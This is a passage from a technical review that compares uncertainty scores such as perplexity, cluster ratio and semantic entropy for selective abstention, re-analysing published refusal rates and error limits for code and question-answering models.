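Samples can also agree because the system left little room for variation. Suppose a single token decides between three answers, and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At a low temperature, ten samples will nearly always give the same answer, although the logits have not changed:

| Temperature | Probability of the top answer | Chance that all ten samples give it |
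|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 93% |

At a temperature of zero the model always picks the likeliest token, so ten samples contain no more information than one.

Valentin and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o on MBPP. Disagreement revealed 54% of the tasks with errors at a temperature of 0.2, 71% at 0.6 and about 80% at 1.0. Part of this increase may occur because higher temperatures cause additional random mistakes, which are easy to detect by comparing samples. Taking more samples also helped. At the default temperature, disagreement revealed 40% of the tasks with errors when GPT-4o wrote two programs for each task, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty.

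Kuhn and colleagues found that higher temperatures made answers more varied but less accurate, and that semantic entropy had its best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues avoided part of this trade-off by computing the score from ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1 and grading a separate answer generated at 0.1. They did not find the method very sensitive to the details of sampling.

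Raising the temperature cannot reveal alternative answers to which the model gives almost no probability. On TruthfulQA, Liu found that the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 40% at 1.0, but only to 38% at 1.5.

### Correct answers that disagree

A model asked ten times to name a European capital might answer London, Paris, Rome, Madrid and Vienna twice each. All ten answers are correct, but the cluster ratio is 0.2 and semantic entropy is 1.61. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared scores for questions with one valid answer and questions with several. When several answers were valid, correct responses scored as more uncertain, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong responses.

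Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow for this by making the comparison depend on the question. Two answers can match if they are equally correct, so London and Paris would match here. But the model that judges the match then has to identify capitals correctly. If it treats Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, it may count that answer as another match, and the same error affects both the answers and the score.

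Code has the same problem when a task has more than one correct output. If a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10, then for the list 1, 9, 4, 6 one program may return 1 and 9 while another returns 4 and 6, and both are right. The incoherence theorem does not apply to such tasks, and a disagreement no longer proves an error. A developer could write a checker that adds up each pair, but that would test correctness directly, so there would be no need to measure agreement.

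Consistency scores can also miss errors when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for a function that rounds prices to whole numbers but doesn't say how to round halves. If all ten programs use Python's built-in `round`, they agree that 2.5 becomes 2, even if the user wanted 3. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models often choose the same arbitrary reading of an ambiguous question each time, so their samples are consistent. Scores based on token probabilities also understated uncertainty on such questions. For some models, asking them to state their confidence in words worked better.

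Ambiguity may explain part of the 19% error that remained on MBPP when all programs agreed. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs can be wrong, although they used a version of MBPP that its creators had checked by hand.

### Outputs that are hard to compare

Grouping programs by their outputs requires those outputs to be repeatable, so Zhou and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks. A correct program that shuffles a list or reads the current time can give different outputs on two runs. Interactive software is also harder to test because its behaviour depends on a sequence of events, so a test input must be a sequence rather than a single value. Code that changes a database or calls an outside service also needs a safe copy of that environment before anyone can run dozens of samples.

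Two versions of a long text may agree on some claims and disagree on others. They may also differ without contradicting each other, as when one sampled biography describes a person's family and another describes her profession.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each biography into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. They scored each claim by averaging the entropy across its questions.

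On 150 claims from 21 biographies, this score had a higher AUROC than two methods that asked the model whether a claim was true. After the filter removed the worst-scoring 20% of claims, however, one of those methods was slightly more accurate on the rest. The procedure also lets the system refuse a single doubtful claim and still release the rest of the biography. This rarely works for programs, because other parts of the code may depend on the faulty line.

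## How do refusal rates compare when both scores must meet the same error limit?

To compare perplexity fairly with a consistency score, which measures agreement between samples, a researcher calibrates a threshold for each on the same tasks, with the same error limit, and counts how many new tasks each filter refuses. Zhou and colleagues did this for Python programs, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did it for answers to questions. The consistency score usually refused fewer tasks, but its advantage varied greatly, and in one case the sequence log-likelihood, which is closely related to perplexity, refused fewer questions.

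### Python programs

Zhou and colleagues tested four open code models on HumanEval and MBPP, using a random 60% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. Each model wrote 64 programs and 64 tests per problem, from which the researchers computed the scores. To determine which tasks a model should refuse, they sampled 256 programs per problem and ran them on the benchmark's own tests. A model should refuse a task if H@3, the probability that three random programs are all wrong, is above 0.2, which means that less than about 42% of its programs are correct. The researchers calibrated with Learn then Test, using a tolerance of 0.2 and 90% confidence.

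They reported most results as precision and F1. Precision is the share of refused tasks that the model should have refused. Recall is the share of tasks the model should have refused that it did refuse, and F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. They did not report recall alone because a filter can reach 100% recall by refusing everything. The next table gives their results in percent, averaged over three runs. The cluster ratio in the table includes their filter for invalid tests.

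| Dataset and model | Perplexity: precision | Perplexity: F1 | Cluster ratio: precision | Cluster ratio: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 36.4 | 53.4 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.2 | 21.4 | 73.3 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama-7B | 72.3 | 81.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| HumanEval, WizardCoder-33B | 40.9 | 37.1 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| MBPP, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 37.2 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
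| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 47.4 |
| MBPP, CodeLlama-7B | 71.2 | 55.5 | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| MBPP, WizardCoder-33B | 38.5 | 34.3 | 69.2 | 63.1 |

The cluster ratio was better on both measures in all eight cases. Its precision averaged 32 percentage points higher on HumanEval and 19 points higher on MBPP. CodeLlama's precision is high with either score partly because it is a weak model that should refuse many tasks, so even random refusals would often be right.

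Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 26.5 points in precision over the best existing method. That figure matches the cluster ratio's average gain on HumanEval alone. The same calculation for MBPP gives 18.4 points.

Much of the advantage seems to come from running the programs. A baseline that asks the language model to check its samples for consistency without executing them had higher precision than perplexity in only three of the eight cases. Running the programs is not enough by itself, though. Another baseline treated the model's own tests as correct and estimated H@3 directly from the share of programs that passed them. Its precision was between 24% and 72%, below the cluster ratio's in every case. The model's tests were more useful for comparing programs with one another than for deciding which were right.

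Since the cluster ratio requires running many programs, Zhou and colleagues also tried giving perplexity a larger budget. On HumanEval, they let it use 256 samples while the cluster ratio still used 64:

| Model | Perplexity, 64 samples: precision / F1 | Perplexity, 256 samples: precision / F1 | Cluster ratio, 64 samples: precision / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 36.4 / 53.4 | 37.0 / 54.4 | 72.0 / 69.9 |
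| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.2 / 21.4 | 17.8 / 30.2 | 73.3 / 53.9 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 40.9 / 37.1 | 39.4 / 52.2 | 61.4 / 66.1 |

Perplexity's precision barely changed for two models and fell for Qwen. More samples can reduce random variation in a score, but they cannot make the score reflect how the programs behave.

The cluster ratio's results were less stable when the tasks changed. With thresholds calibrated on MBPP, its precision on HumanEval was similar or better for CodeLlama and WizardCoder, but five points lower for DeepSeek-Coder. For Qwen, it fell from 73% to 41%. Zhou and colleagues describe the overall decline as not significant, which obscures the drop for Qwen.

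### How much did perplexity really refuse?

Precision and F1 do not show how many tasks a filter refuses. The refusal rates of over 80% and 30% come from a separate plot for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, with a tolerance of 0.2. For this plot Zhou and colleagues used the plain cluster ratio, without the filter for invalid tests, because it has only one threshold to vary. They give no refusal rates for the other seven combinations of model and dataset, but we can estimate them from precision $P$ and F1. Rearranging the definition of F1 gives the recall:

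$$R = \frac{F_1 \cdot P}{2P - F_1}$$

For perplexity with Qwen on MBPP, the recall is 31%. If π is the share of tasks that the model should refuse, a filter correctly refuses a share $\pi R$ of all tasks. These make up a share $P$ of its refusals, so

$$\text{abstention rate} = \frac{\pi R}{P}$$

We do not know π, but no filter can refuse more than 100% of the tasks, and this limits how large π can be. CodeHalu, another baseline, had a precision of 30% and a recall of 91% on the same tasks, so π is at most 33%. Perplexity therefore refused at most 26% of the tasks, not 80%.

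The score that refuses more tasks in the table refuses fewer in the plot. In the table, the plain cluster ratio has a precision of 40% and a recall of 53% on the same model and dataset, so it refuses about 1.7 times as many tasks as perplexity, whatever the value of π. In the plot, perplexity refuses more than 2.6 times as many tasks as the cluster ratio. The table and the plot must therefore use different thresholds. If the table's perplexity threshold was valid, perplexity did not have to refuse 80% of tasks to meet the limit.

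The same calculation gives the following recalls and upper limits on the abstention rate for each model. The cluster ratio again includes the filter for invalid tests.

| Dataset and model | Perplexity: recall | Perplexity: refused at most | Cluster ratio: recall | Cluster ratio: refused at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 100% | 100% | 68% | 34% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21% | 16% | 43% | 10% |
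| HumanEval, CodeLlama-7B | 94% | 94% | 92% | 72% |
| HumanEval, WizardCoder-33B | 34% | 26% | 72% | 37% |
| MBPP, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 82% | 80% | 67% | 36% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 31% | 26% | 46% | 31% |
| MBPP, CodeLlama-7B | 45% | 36% | 80% | 57% |
| MBPP, WizardCoder-33B | 31% | 28% | 58% | 29% |

These estimates are approximate because the published figures average three runs, and the formula gives an impossible recall of 102% for perplexity with 256 samples and DeepSeek-Coder. The estimates still show that perplexity's refusal rate varied widely within one study at one tolerance. Perplexity refused more tasks than the cluster ratio in four cases and fewer in the other four, though the difference for WizardCoder on MBPP is negligible. Where perplexity refused fewer, it also let through more tasks that the model should have refused.

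For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, perplexity probably refused everything. Its recall is 100%, and its precision of 36.4% is what a filter would get by refusing all 66 test problems if the model should have refused 24 of them. Another baseline, CLM, has identical results. CLM refuses a task when its set of candidate responses is empty, so it may have refused everything too. However, the matching figures do not prove this, because the two methods also had nearly identical results for Qwen on HumanEval, where perplexity's recall was only 21%.

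The same calculation explains Qwen's results when perplexity used 256 samples. Recall rose from 21% to 100% while precision fell to 17.8%, which is also consistent with refusing every task, so a user would not notice the rise in F1 as an improvement.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiments with H@5 in place of H@3 and concluded that the results hardly changed. But perplexity's recall for Qwen on MBPP, the case in the plot, was 31% with H@3 and 95% with H@5. Perplexity's H@5 results for Qwen and WizardCoder on HumanEval also match those from the 256-sample experiment almost exactly, even though changing $k$ changes which tasks the model should refuse. This check therefore does little to support the perplexity results.

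### Which risk does the 80% figure refer to?

If the plot shows marginal risk, refusing 80% of tasks at random would meet the limit of 0.2. For Qwen on MBPP, refusing 57% at random would be enough, because at most a third of the tasks have an H@3 above 0.2. Even if H@3 were 1 for all of these and 0.2 for the rest, its average would be 0.47, and answering only 43% of the tasks would lower the marginal risk to 0.2.

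This figure rises because calibration has to leave a margin for chance. With about 580 calibration tasks, 100 candidate thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, a random filter would have to refuse about 74% under Hoeffding's inequality. Perplexity would have to be worse than random to need a refusal rate above 80% under this definition. But in the table, 39% of its refusals for Qwen on MBPP were right, compared with at most 33% for random refusals.

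Based on the numbers, the plot therefore probably shows the average risk among admitted tasks, although Zhou and colleagues label it "admission risk", their name for the marginal measure. If so, the earlier calculations for selective limits apply to this result. In the equal-variance model, a score with an AUROC of 0.65 has to refuse 57% of outputs to lower the error rate from 30% to 20%, and a slightly weaker score might have to refuse 80%.

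On that reading, the gap between 80% and 30% is evidence that perplexity ranked tasks much worse than the cluster ratio did for this model and dataset. If the plot shows marginal risk instead, random refusals could also explain the 80% figure, so it isn't evidence of how well or badly perplexity ranks tasks. Under either reading, the result doesn't show that perplexity filters typically refuse 80% of tasks.

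### Answers from Gemini Pro

In an older experiment that reported refusal rates directly, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a 2023 version of Google's Gemini Pro to answer questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences. The model's answers to TriviaQA questions were mostly short. The Temporal Sequences questions were about when a person could have gone somewhere, given where witnesses saw them during the day. The model sometimes answered a question whose reference answer was "1pm to 4pm" with a paragraph that went through every sighting.

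The system either gave the model's most likely response, generated at a temperature of zero, or refused. The likelihood score was the sequence log-likelihood of that response, which, unlike perplexity, is not divided by length. Dividing by length reportedly never gave better results in these experiments. For the consistency scores, the model wrote ten more answers at a temperature of 0.9. Match count is the number of these that Gemini judged similar to the response, comparing one pair at a time. Expected match count uses a single prompt asking how many of the ten agree with the response. It is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

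They calibrated a threshold for each score with conformal risk control and measured refusals on a separate fifth of the questions. The limit applied to marginal risk. With the largest calibration sets, of 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA, the share of questions refused was:

| Dataset and error limit | Log-likelihood | Match count | Expected match count |
|---|---|---|---|
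| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 61.4% | 40.5% | 33.1% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 21.9% | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | 54.4% | 100% | 65.3% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | 37.1% | 14.0% | 11.5% |

On Temporal Sequences, the likelihood score refused about twice as many questions as expected match count at both limits. Without refusals, about 12% of the answers were wrong, so refusing 59% of the questions at random would have met the 5% limit. The likelihood score refused slightly more than that. It still did better than random refusal, which would have had to refuse about 69% of the questions to match its marginal risk of 3.8% on the test questions. Expected match count had a marginal risk of 3.5% and refused only a third of the questions.

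This comparison may favour the consistency scores a little. On Temporal Sequences, Gemini used the same prompt to rate how similar its samples were to each other and to grade the answers against the reference. If it tends to misrate a certain kind of answer, the same mistake can affect both the match count and the grade. The researchers checked 100 of the grades by hand and found four mistakes, so this effect is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

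Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues say the scores perform quite similarly on TriviaQA, but the refusal rates differ widely there too. The likelihood score refused fewer questions than either consistency score at the 10% limit, but more than twice as many as either at the 20% limit.

The match-count filter refused everything at the 10% limit because match count takes only whole values from 0 to 10, so it cannot distinguish between answers that all ten samples match. Requiring all ten to match is the strictest threshold short of refusing everything. Results from smaller calibration sets imply that about 81% of the test questions met this threshold and that about 15% of those answers were wrong. The marginal risk was therefore about 12%, which is above the limit. Consistent errors are a problem for both scores, but expected match count can take values between the whole numbers, so it could still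 separate some of these answers and release about a third of them.

At the 20% limit, the log-likelihood filter refused 37% of the test answers, but the error rate did not fall. About 20% of the answers were wrong before filtering, and about 23% of the remaining answers were wrong afterward. With only 200 test questions, this increase could be due to chance, but the filter clearly did not remove many errors.

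A likely reason is that the score adds up log-probabilities. The median threshold was about −20. Even at a perplexity of 2, an answer needs about 29 tokens to fall below that value, so the filter was mainly refusing long answers. A TriviaQA answer counted as correct if it contained at least half of the words in the reference answer, and long answers have more chances to include those words. At the stricter 10% limit, the same score worked better, and 14% of the released answers were wrong.

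The amount of calibration data also affected the comparison. For Temporal Sequences with a 5% limit, calibration sets of 10 or 15 questions gave every score a 100% refusal rate, because the one error that the rule adds exceeds the limit by itself. With 100 questions, still well below the full calibration set, the refusal rate was already much higher for log-likelihood (70%) than for match count (39%) or expected match count (38%).

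### A limit on errors among released programs

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, limited selective risk rather than marginal risk. Their default score was the average log-probability per token, which ranks programs the same way perplexity does. They did not compare it with a consistency score in their main experiments, but their results show how much a perplexity filter refuses when selective risk is limited.

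They labelled programs by fuzzing, which means running a reference solution on many automatically varied inputs and recording its outputs. This gave them at least 600 tests per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed at least 65% of the tests, although the usual measure of correctness gave nearly the same error rates. They then split the data at random 50 times, with 80% for calibration and 20% for testing, and required 90% confidence. The average results for GPT-4o were:

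| Dataset | Limit on selective risk | Error rate without a filter | Error rate among released programs | Problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 66.3% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 0.4% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 83.6% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On MBPP and Mercury, the model already made fewer errors than the limit allowed, so almost no refusals were needed. On HumanEval, the model was also within the limit without a filter, yet the filter refused 84% of the problems, more than the 80% that Zhou and colleagues reported. A poor ranking is not the main cause of this high refusal rate.

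The main cause is the small dataset. HumanEval's 164 problems leave at most 131 for calibration. Suppose 27 of those 131 programs are wrong, or 20.6%. At the confidence level Jeong and colleagues used for each candidate threshold, the upper bound on the error rate is about 30%. They add five percentage points because even hundreds of tests can mislabel a program. The resulting 35% exceeds the 30% limit, so the system cannot release everything, and releasing fewer programs makes the bound less precise. When they left out the five points, the share refused fell to 42%. The results also varied widely between random splits.

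APPS is more informative because its unfiltered error rate, 43%, was above the 30% limit. Even a perfect score would have had to refuse 19% of the problems to meet that limit. Kotte splits the lowest abstention rate a given score can achieve into a minimum of this kind and two additional terms. The first arises when errors vary in severity, and is zero when every output is simply right or wrong. The second reflects how far the score fails to order outputs by risk.

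We can use another result to estimate how many refusals come from poor ordering. When Jeong and colleagues released the half of the programs with the best scores, without any guarantee, 29.1% of those programs were wrong. Perplexity therefore had to refuse about 50% of the problems to reach the limit, about 31 percentage points more than a perfect score. The guarantee accounts for the other 16 points of the 66% refusal rate. Most of those 16 points come from the five-point allowance for mislabelled programs, since the filter refused only 54% without it. However, they found that the error rate exceeded the limit too often without the allowance.

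For the same model, score and problems, the refusal rate could differ by a factor of two depending on how risk is defined, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without that definition. Fitting the equal-variance model to the released programs on APPS gives an AUROC of about 0.72. Ignoring the extra refusals needed for the guarantee, this filter would have to refuse 73% of the problems to meet a 20% limit on selective risk, but only 36% to meet a 20% limit on marginal risk. Random refusal would meet the marginal limit by refusing 54% of the problems.

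How a developer labels the calibration programs can affect the refusal rate even more. When Jeong and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it matched the reference solution exactly, the filter refused more than 99% of the problems in every dataset, although the perplexity scores had not changed. Nearly all of the correct programs differed from the reference text, so the calibration procedure treated them as errors.

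Jeong and colleagues found no perplexity threshold that met the 30% limit on APPS for CodeLlama-13B, a weaker model. They attribute this to a poorly calibrated score and cite earlier work on text, *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023). That paper considers two scores for the same procedure, an answer's probability and its agreement with other samples, and proves that a single threshold can meet any error limit if the score is calibrated against true correctness. But calibrating perplexity would not help CodeLlama if the programs stayed in the same order. CodeLlama would need a score whose top-ranked programs are wrong less often.

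### When agreement cannot meet the limit

Consistency scores can fail in the same way. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. It compared agreement between samples with a combination of several signals, choosing each threshold on half of the questions and measuring errors on the other half:

| Limit on selective risk | Agreement alone: answered | All signals: answered | All signals: error rate among answers |
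|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 0% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 0% | 58% | 38% |

No threshold on agreement alone met even the 40% error limit, because too many of the queries with the highest agreement among samples were wrong. Agreement was still better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.675 when queries were compared as strings. That is similar to the values for likelihood scores on trivia.

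In this comparison, sampling more than once was not enough to keep refusals low. A stronger consistency score, such as one that compares the rows the queries return, might still do so. The comparison doesn't show that perplexity would have done better, since there are no refusal rates for perplexity alone. The combined score also refused many more questions when the error limit had to be statistically guaranteed. The only limit that could be certified was 40%, and at that limit the score answered 16% of the questions instead of 58%.

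In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a selector based only on confidence answered 89% of the problems, and 97% of those answers were correct. Self-consistency, which chose among answers by their agreement, never refused and was correct on 91% of all the problems. The two were not working under the same error limit, so the difference in accuracy does not show that confidence is the better score. A consistency score with a threshold could also have refused its least certain tenth.

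The same study tested selectors that use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They accepted about 21% of the problems, and the best of them had an accuracy of about 93%. When the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, the calibrated selectors refused every problem. A formal check can therefore cause as many refusals as a weak confidence score if the check rarely succeeds or if the calibration data cannot support the required guarantee.

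### The models are old

None of the models named in these comparisons is a frontier model from 2026. Zhou and colleagues tested four code models, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested a Gemini Pro model, all from 2023 and 2024. Jeong and colleagues presented their work at a 2026 conference, but the newest models they tested, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are from 2025.

Newer models would probably refuse far fewer of these tasks with either score, because they make fewer errors. GPT-4o already needed almost no refusals on Mercury. It is less clear which score would lead to fewer refusals on tasks hard enough to produce many errors. A stronger model may make fewer errors that vary between samples and repeat a larger share of its errors, as Claude 4 Opus did in tests by Valentin and colleagues. The cluster ratio's advantage over perplexity in 2023 and 2024 models may therefore shrink, but perplexity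 could also become less useful for detecting these repeated errors. To find out, researchers would have to calibrate both scores on current models with harder tasks and report coverage and selective risk together.

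## Can a better likelihood score, or a combination, reduce the refusals?

Perplexity is only one way to turn token probabilities into a score. A developer can also add the log-probabilities without averaging them, score only the least certain tokens, or combine likelihood with agreement between samples. Some of these changes allow a system to answer far more questions at the same error limit, but the gain depends heavily on the task. Most studies report AUROC or accuracy, which give only a rough indication of the effect on refusals.

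### Sum or average

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured coverage directly. Five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Phalod scored each option instead of having the models write answers. The score was the log-probability of the option's text, either summed or averaged over its tokens, and a softmax across the options turned the scores into probabilities. The option with the highest probability was the model's answer, and that probability was the confidence score.

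A third score, self-verification, was the probability the same model gave to "True" as against "False" when asked whether the answer chosen by the averaged score was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions answered was:

| Dataset and limit on selective risk | Averaged score | Summed score | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 10% | 0.9% | 33.4% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, 20% | 2.6% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
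| TruthfulQA, 10% | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA, 20% | 0.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |

With the averaged score, the system had to refuse more than 97% of the questions in every case. The summed score used the same token probabilities and cut refusals on ARC-Challenge to 67% at the stricter limit and 32% at the looser one. Self-verification was the best score on ARC-Challenge at the 10% limit but was nearly useless on TruthfulQA, where a model that answers with a misconception will probably also rate that answer as true.

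The averaged score probably did so badly because of the softmax. Suppose one question has two options of ten tokens each, with summed log-probabilities of −4 and −9, and another has two options of two tokens each, with −1 and −3. With summed scores, the softmax gives the better option a probability of 0.99 in the first question and 0.88 in the second. Averaging shrinks the gap between the long options from 5 to 0.5 and the gap between the short ones from 2 to 1, so the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.73. The second question now gets the higher probability, even though the summed scores were further apart in the first. A filter on free text has no list of options to compare, so this advantage of the sum may not carry over.

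The lowest coverage figures also represent very few questions. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so 0.9% is about ten of them, and 0.3% or 0.4% of TruthfulQA is two or three. A couple of wrong answers ranked among the most confident can make coverage this low. Phalod chose each threshold on the same questions used to measure the error rate, so a system that had to guarantee its error limit would answer fewer.

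Summing and averaging can also produce different answers to the same question. With the summed score, 76.5% of answers were correct on the 80% of ARC-Challenge questions kept, which means at least 61% were correct across all questions. With the averaged score, 60% were correct across all questions. Some of the summed score's higher coverage may therefore come from better answers rather than better ranking.

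Across the five models and two datasets, the summed score had the higher AUROC in eight of ten cases. The exceptions were TinyLlama-1.1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, both on TruthfulQA. On ARC-Challenge, these two models got only 28% of the questions right, and no score let them answer more than 0.1% of the questions at either limit. Self-verification was sensitive to the prompt's wording. A new opening sentence raised its AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62. For TinyLlama on the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.36 or 0.37, so the model tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

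For longer outputs, the sum has another advantage because it penalises length. *TokUR* (2025) reports that dividing by length lowered the AUROC of log-likelihood on three sets of mathematics problems. Length alone, with shorter solutions ranked as more reliable, was a competitive score on all three. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also found no benefit from dividing by length. Models often produce longer outputs when they have difficulty with a problem, so penalising length helps identify unreliable answers.

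A long program may simply be the right answer to a large task, so Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, divide the score by length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that this averaging removes only part of the length bias. The total and average scores use the same token probabilities, so a developer can try both on separate labelled tasks before calibration with almost no extra computation.

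### The least certain tokens

Averaging over all tokens can hide one doubtful token among many safe ones. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) presents a score that averages only the five highest token entropies in a program, which come from the tokens where the model was least certain.

The study tested five open models on HumanEval, MBPP and two levels of APPS. The next table gives the average AUROC over the four sets. "Best borrowed baseline" is the strongest existing method for natural language. For every model, this was a method that compared the text of ten sampled programs. The ensemble combines top-5 entropy with two other signals.

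| Model | Mean entropy | Top-5 entropy | Best borrowed baseline | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.657 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.504 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.483 | 0.588 | 0.689 | 0.770 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.547 | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.791 |
| Average | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.696 | 0.776 |

Mean entropy, which is close to perplexity, was barely better than chance on average. Mean token probability was no better, with an AUROC of 0.561. Using only the five least certain tokens raised the AUROC for every language model, by between 0.065 and 0.126. In the equal-variance model, with a base error rate of 30% and a 20% limit on errors among accepted outputs, raising the AUROC from 0.563 to 0.655 would reduce refusals from 98% to 55%, and raising it to 0.776 would reduce them to 25%.

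Top-5 entropy matched the best borrowed baseline on Qwen3-14B and slightly exceeded it on Devstral-Small, but scored about 0.10 lower on Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. One method based on agreement between samples, which groups programs by symbolic analysis of their behaviour, averaged only 0.596.

Performance rose as the number of most uncertain tokens used in the score increased from one to five, then levelled off. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, top-5 entropy also beat mean entropy in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, by 0.04 to 0.16.

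Some of the gain may come from program length. A long program has more tokens, so its five highest token entropies tend to be higher even if the model is no less certain at a typical step. Hard problems often need longer programs and produce more errors, so top-5 entropy could predict errors partly because it tracks length. *Code Is More Than Text* does not include length among its baselines, so the size of this effect is unknown.

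The study also computed top-5 entropy separately for code and comments with Qwen3-14B. The AUROC was 0.716 for code alone and 0.375 for comments alone, which is worse than chance because programs with more uncertain comments were more likely to be correct. Using all tokens gave 0.728, so a filter should not necessarily ignore comments, but the gain over code alone is small and could be noise.

The ensemble combines top-5 entropy with two signals that depend on agreement. For the first, the model writes ten plain-language plans for solving the problem, and the system measures how similar they are. For the second, the model writes ten tests, and the system records the share the program passes. The system ranks the programs on each signal and averages the ranks, weighting each agreement signal at 40% and top-5 entropy at 20%.

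Most of the ensemble's strength seems to come from the tests, which averaged 0.752 on their own. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.748. It fell to 0.617 without the tests, but only to 0.746 without top-5 entropy. But MBPP is an unfavourable case for entropy. On the easier APPS problems, top-5 entropy alone reached 0.813 for Qwen3-14B, higher than the ensemble's 0.792. *Code Is More Than Text* describes the ensemble as the top method on every benchmark, which its own results contradict.

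### A theory of likelihood and agreement

In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) combine likelihood with agreement because the two have different weaknesses. In their setup, a model writes several reasoning chains for a problem, each ending in an answer. (This paper is separate from the study of programming tasks by Zhou, Li and colleagues.)

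Let $p$ be the model's true probability of giving a certain answer and $\hat{p}$ an estimate of it from $n$ sampled chains. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the estimate is right on average, its expected squared distance from $c$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p}-c)^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p}-p)^2\right]}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{model error}}$$

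Estimation error comes from having too few samples. Model error would remain even with unlimited samples, because the model does not give correct answers a probability of 1 and wrong answers a probability of 0.

When a system counts votes, $\hat{p}$ is the share of chains that end in the answer, and the estimation error with $n$ chains is $p(1-p)/n$. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6, going from ten chains to forty reduces the estimation error from 0.024 to 0.006, but the model error stays at 0.16.

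A likelihood score doesn't require estimating probabilities by counting samples. Once a chain appears, the system has its exact probability, so the only uncertainty is whether the chain appears. The chance of missing a chain with probability $q$ in $n$ samples is $(1-q)^n$, which falls exponentially. If $q$ is 0.25, the chance is 24% with five samples and 0.3% with twenty. But the model error is larger than with counting, because many chains can lead to the same correct answer and each has only part of its probability. If the answer is correct and one such chain has a probability of 0.25, the model error is $(1-0.25)^2 \approx 0.56$.

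The combined method adds the probabilities of the different sampled chains that end in the same answer. Suppose two chains, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, lead to the correct answer, 12, and a third, with a probability of 0.45, leads to 15. In five samples, the third chain might appear three times and the other two once each, so a majority vote would choose 15. Adding the probabilities gives 0.55 for 12 and 0.45 for 15, so the combined method chooses 12.

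This example has only three possible chains. A 200-token chain with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.00004, and 100 samples would almost certainly miss it. Zhou, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential advantage disappears when probabilities are this low, so their system discards improbable chains before adding up the rest. It fits two overlapping distributions to the chains' probabilities and drops chains that more likely belong to the lower one, unless their probability is above the average. Their proof that pruning helps assumes that the threshold equals the true probability of the correct answer, which is unknown in deployment.

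They tested the method on four sets of mathematics problems with InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B. The next table shows how many samples each method needed to match the best accuracy of majority voting:

| Dataset | Best accuracy with voting | Samples, voting | Samples, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.6% | 64 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 28.3% | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 11.1% | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 9.4% | 128 | 48 |

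With the same number of samples, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 26.1%. For another model, DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the gain was less than 0.6 percentage points on every dataset.

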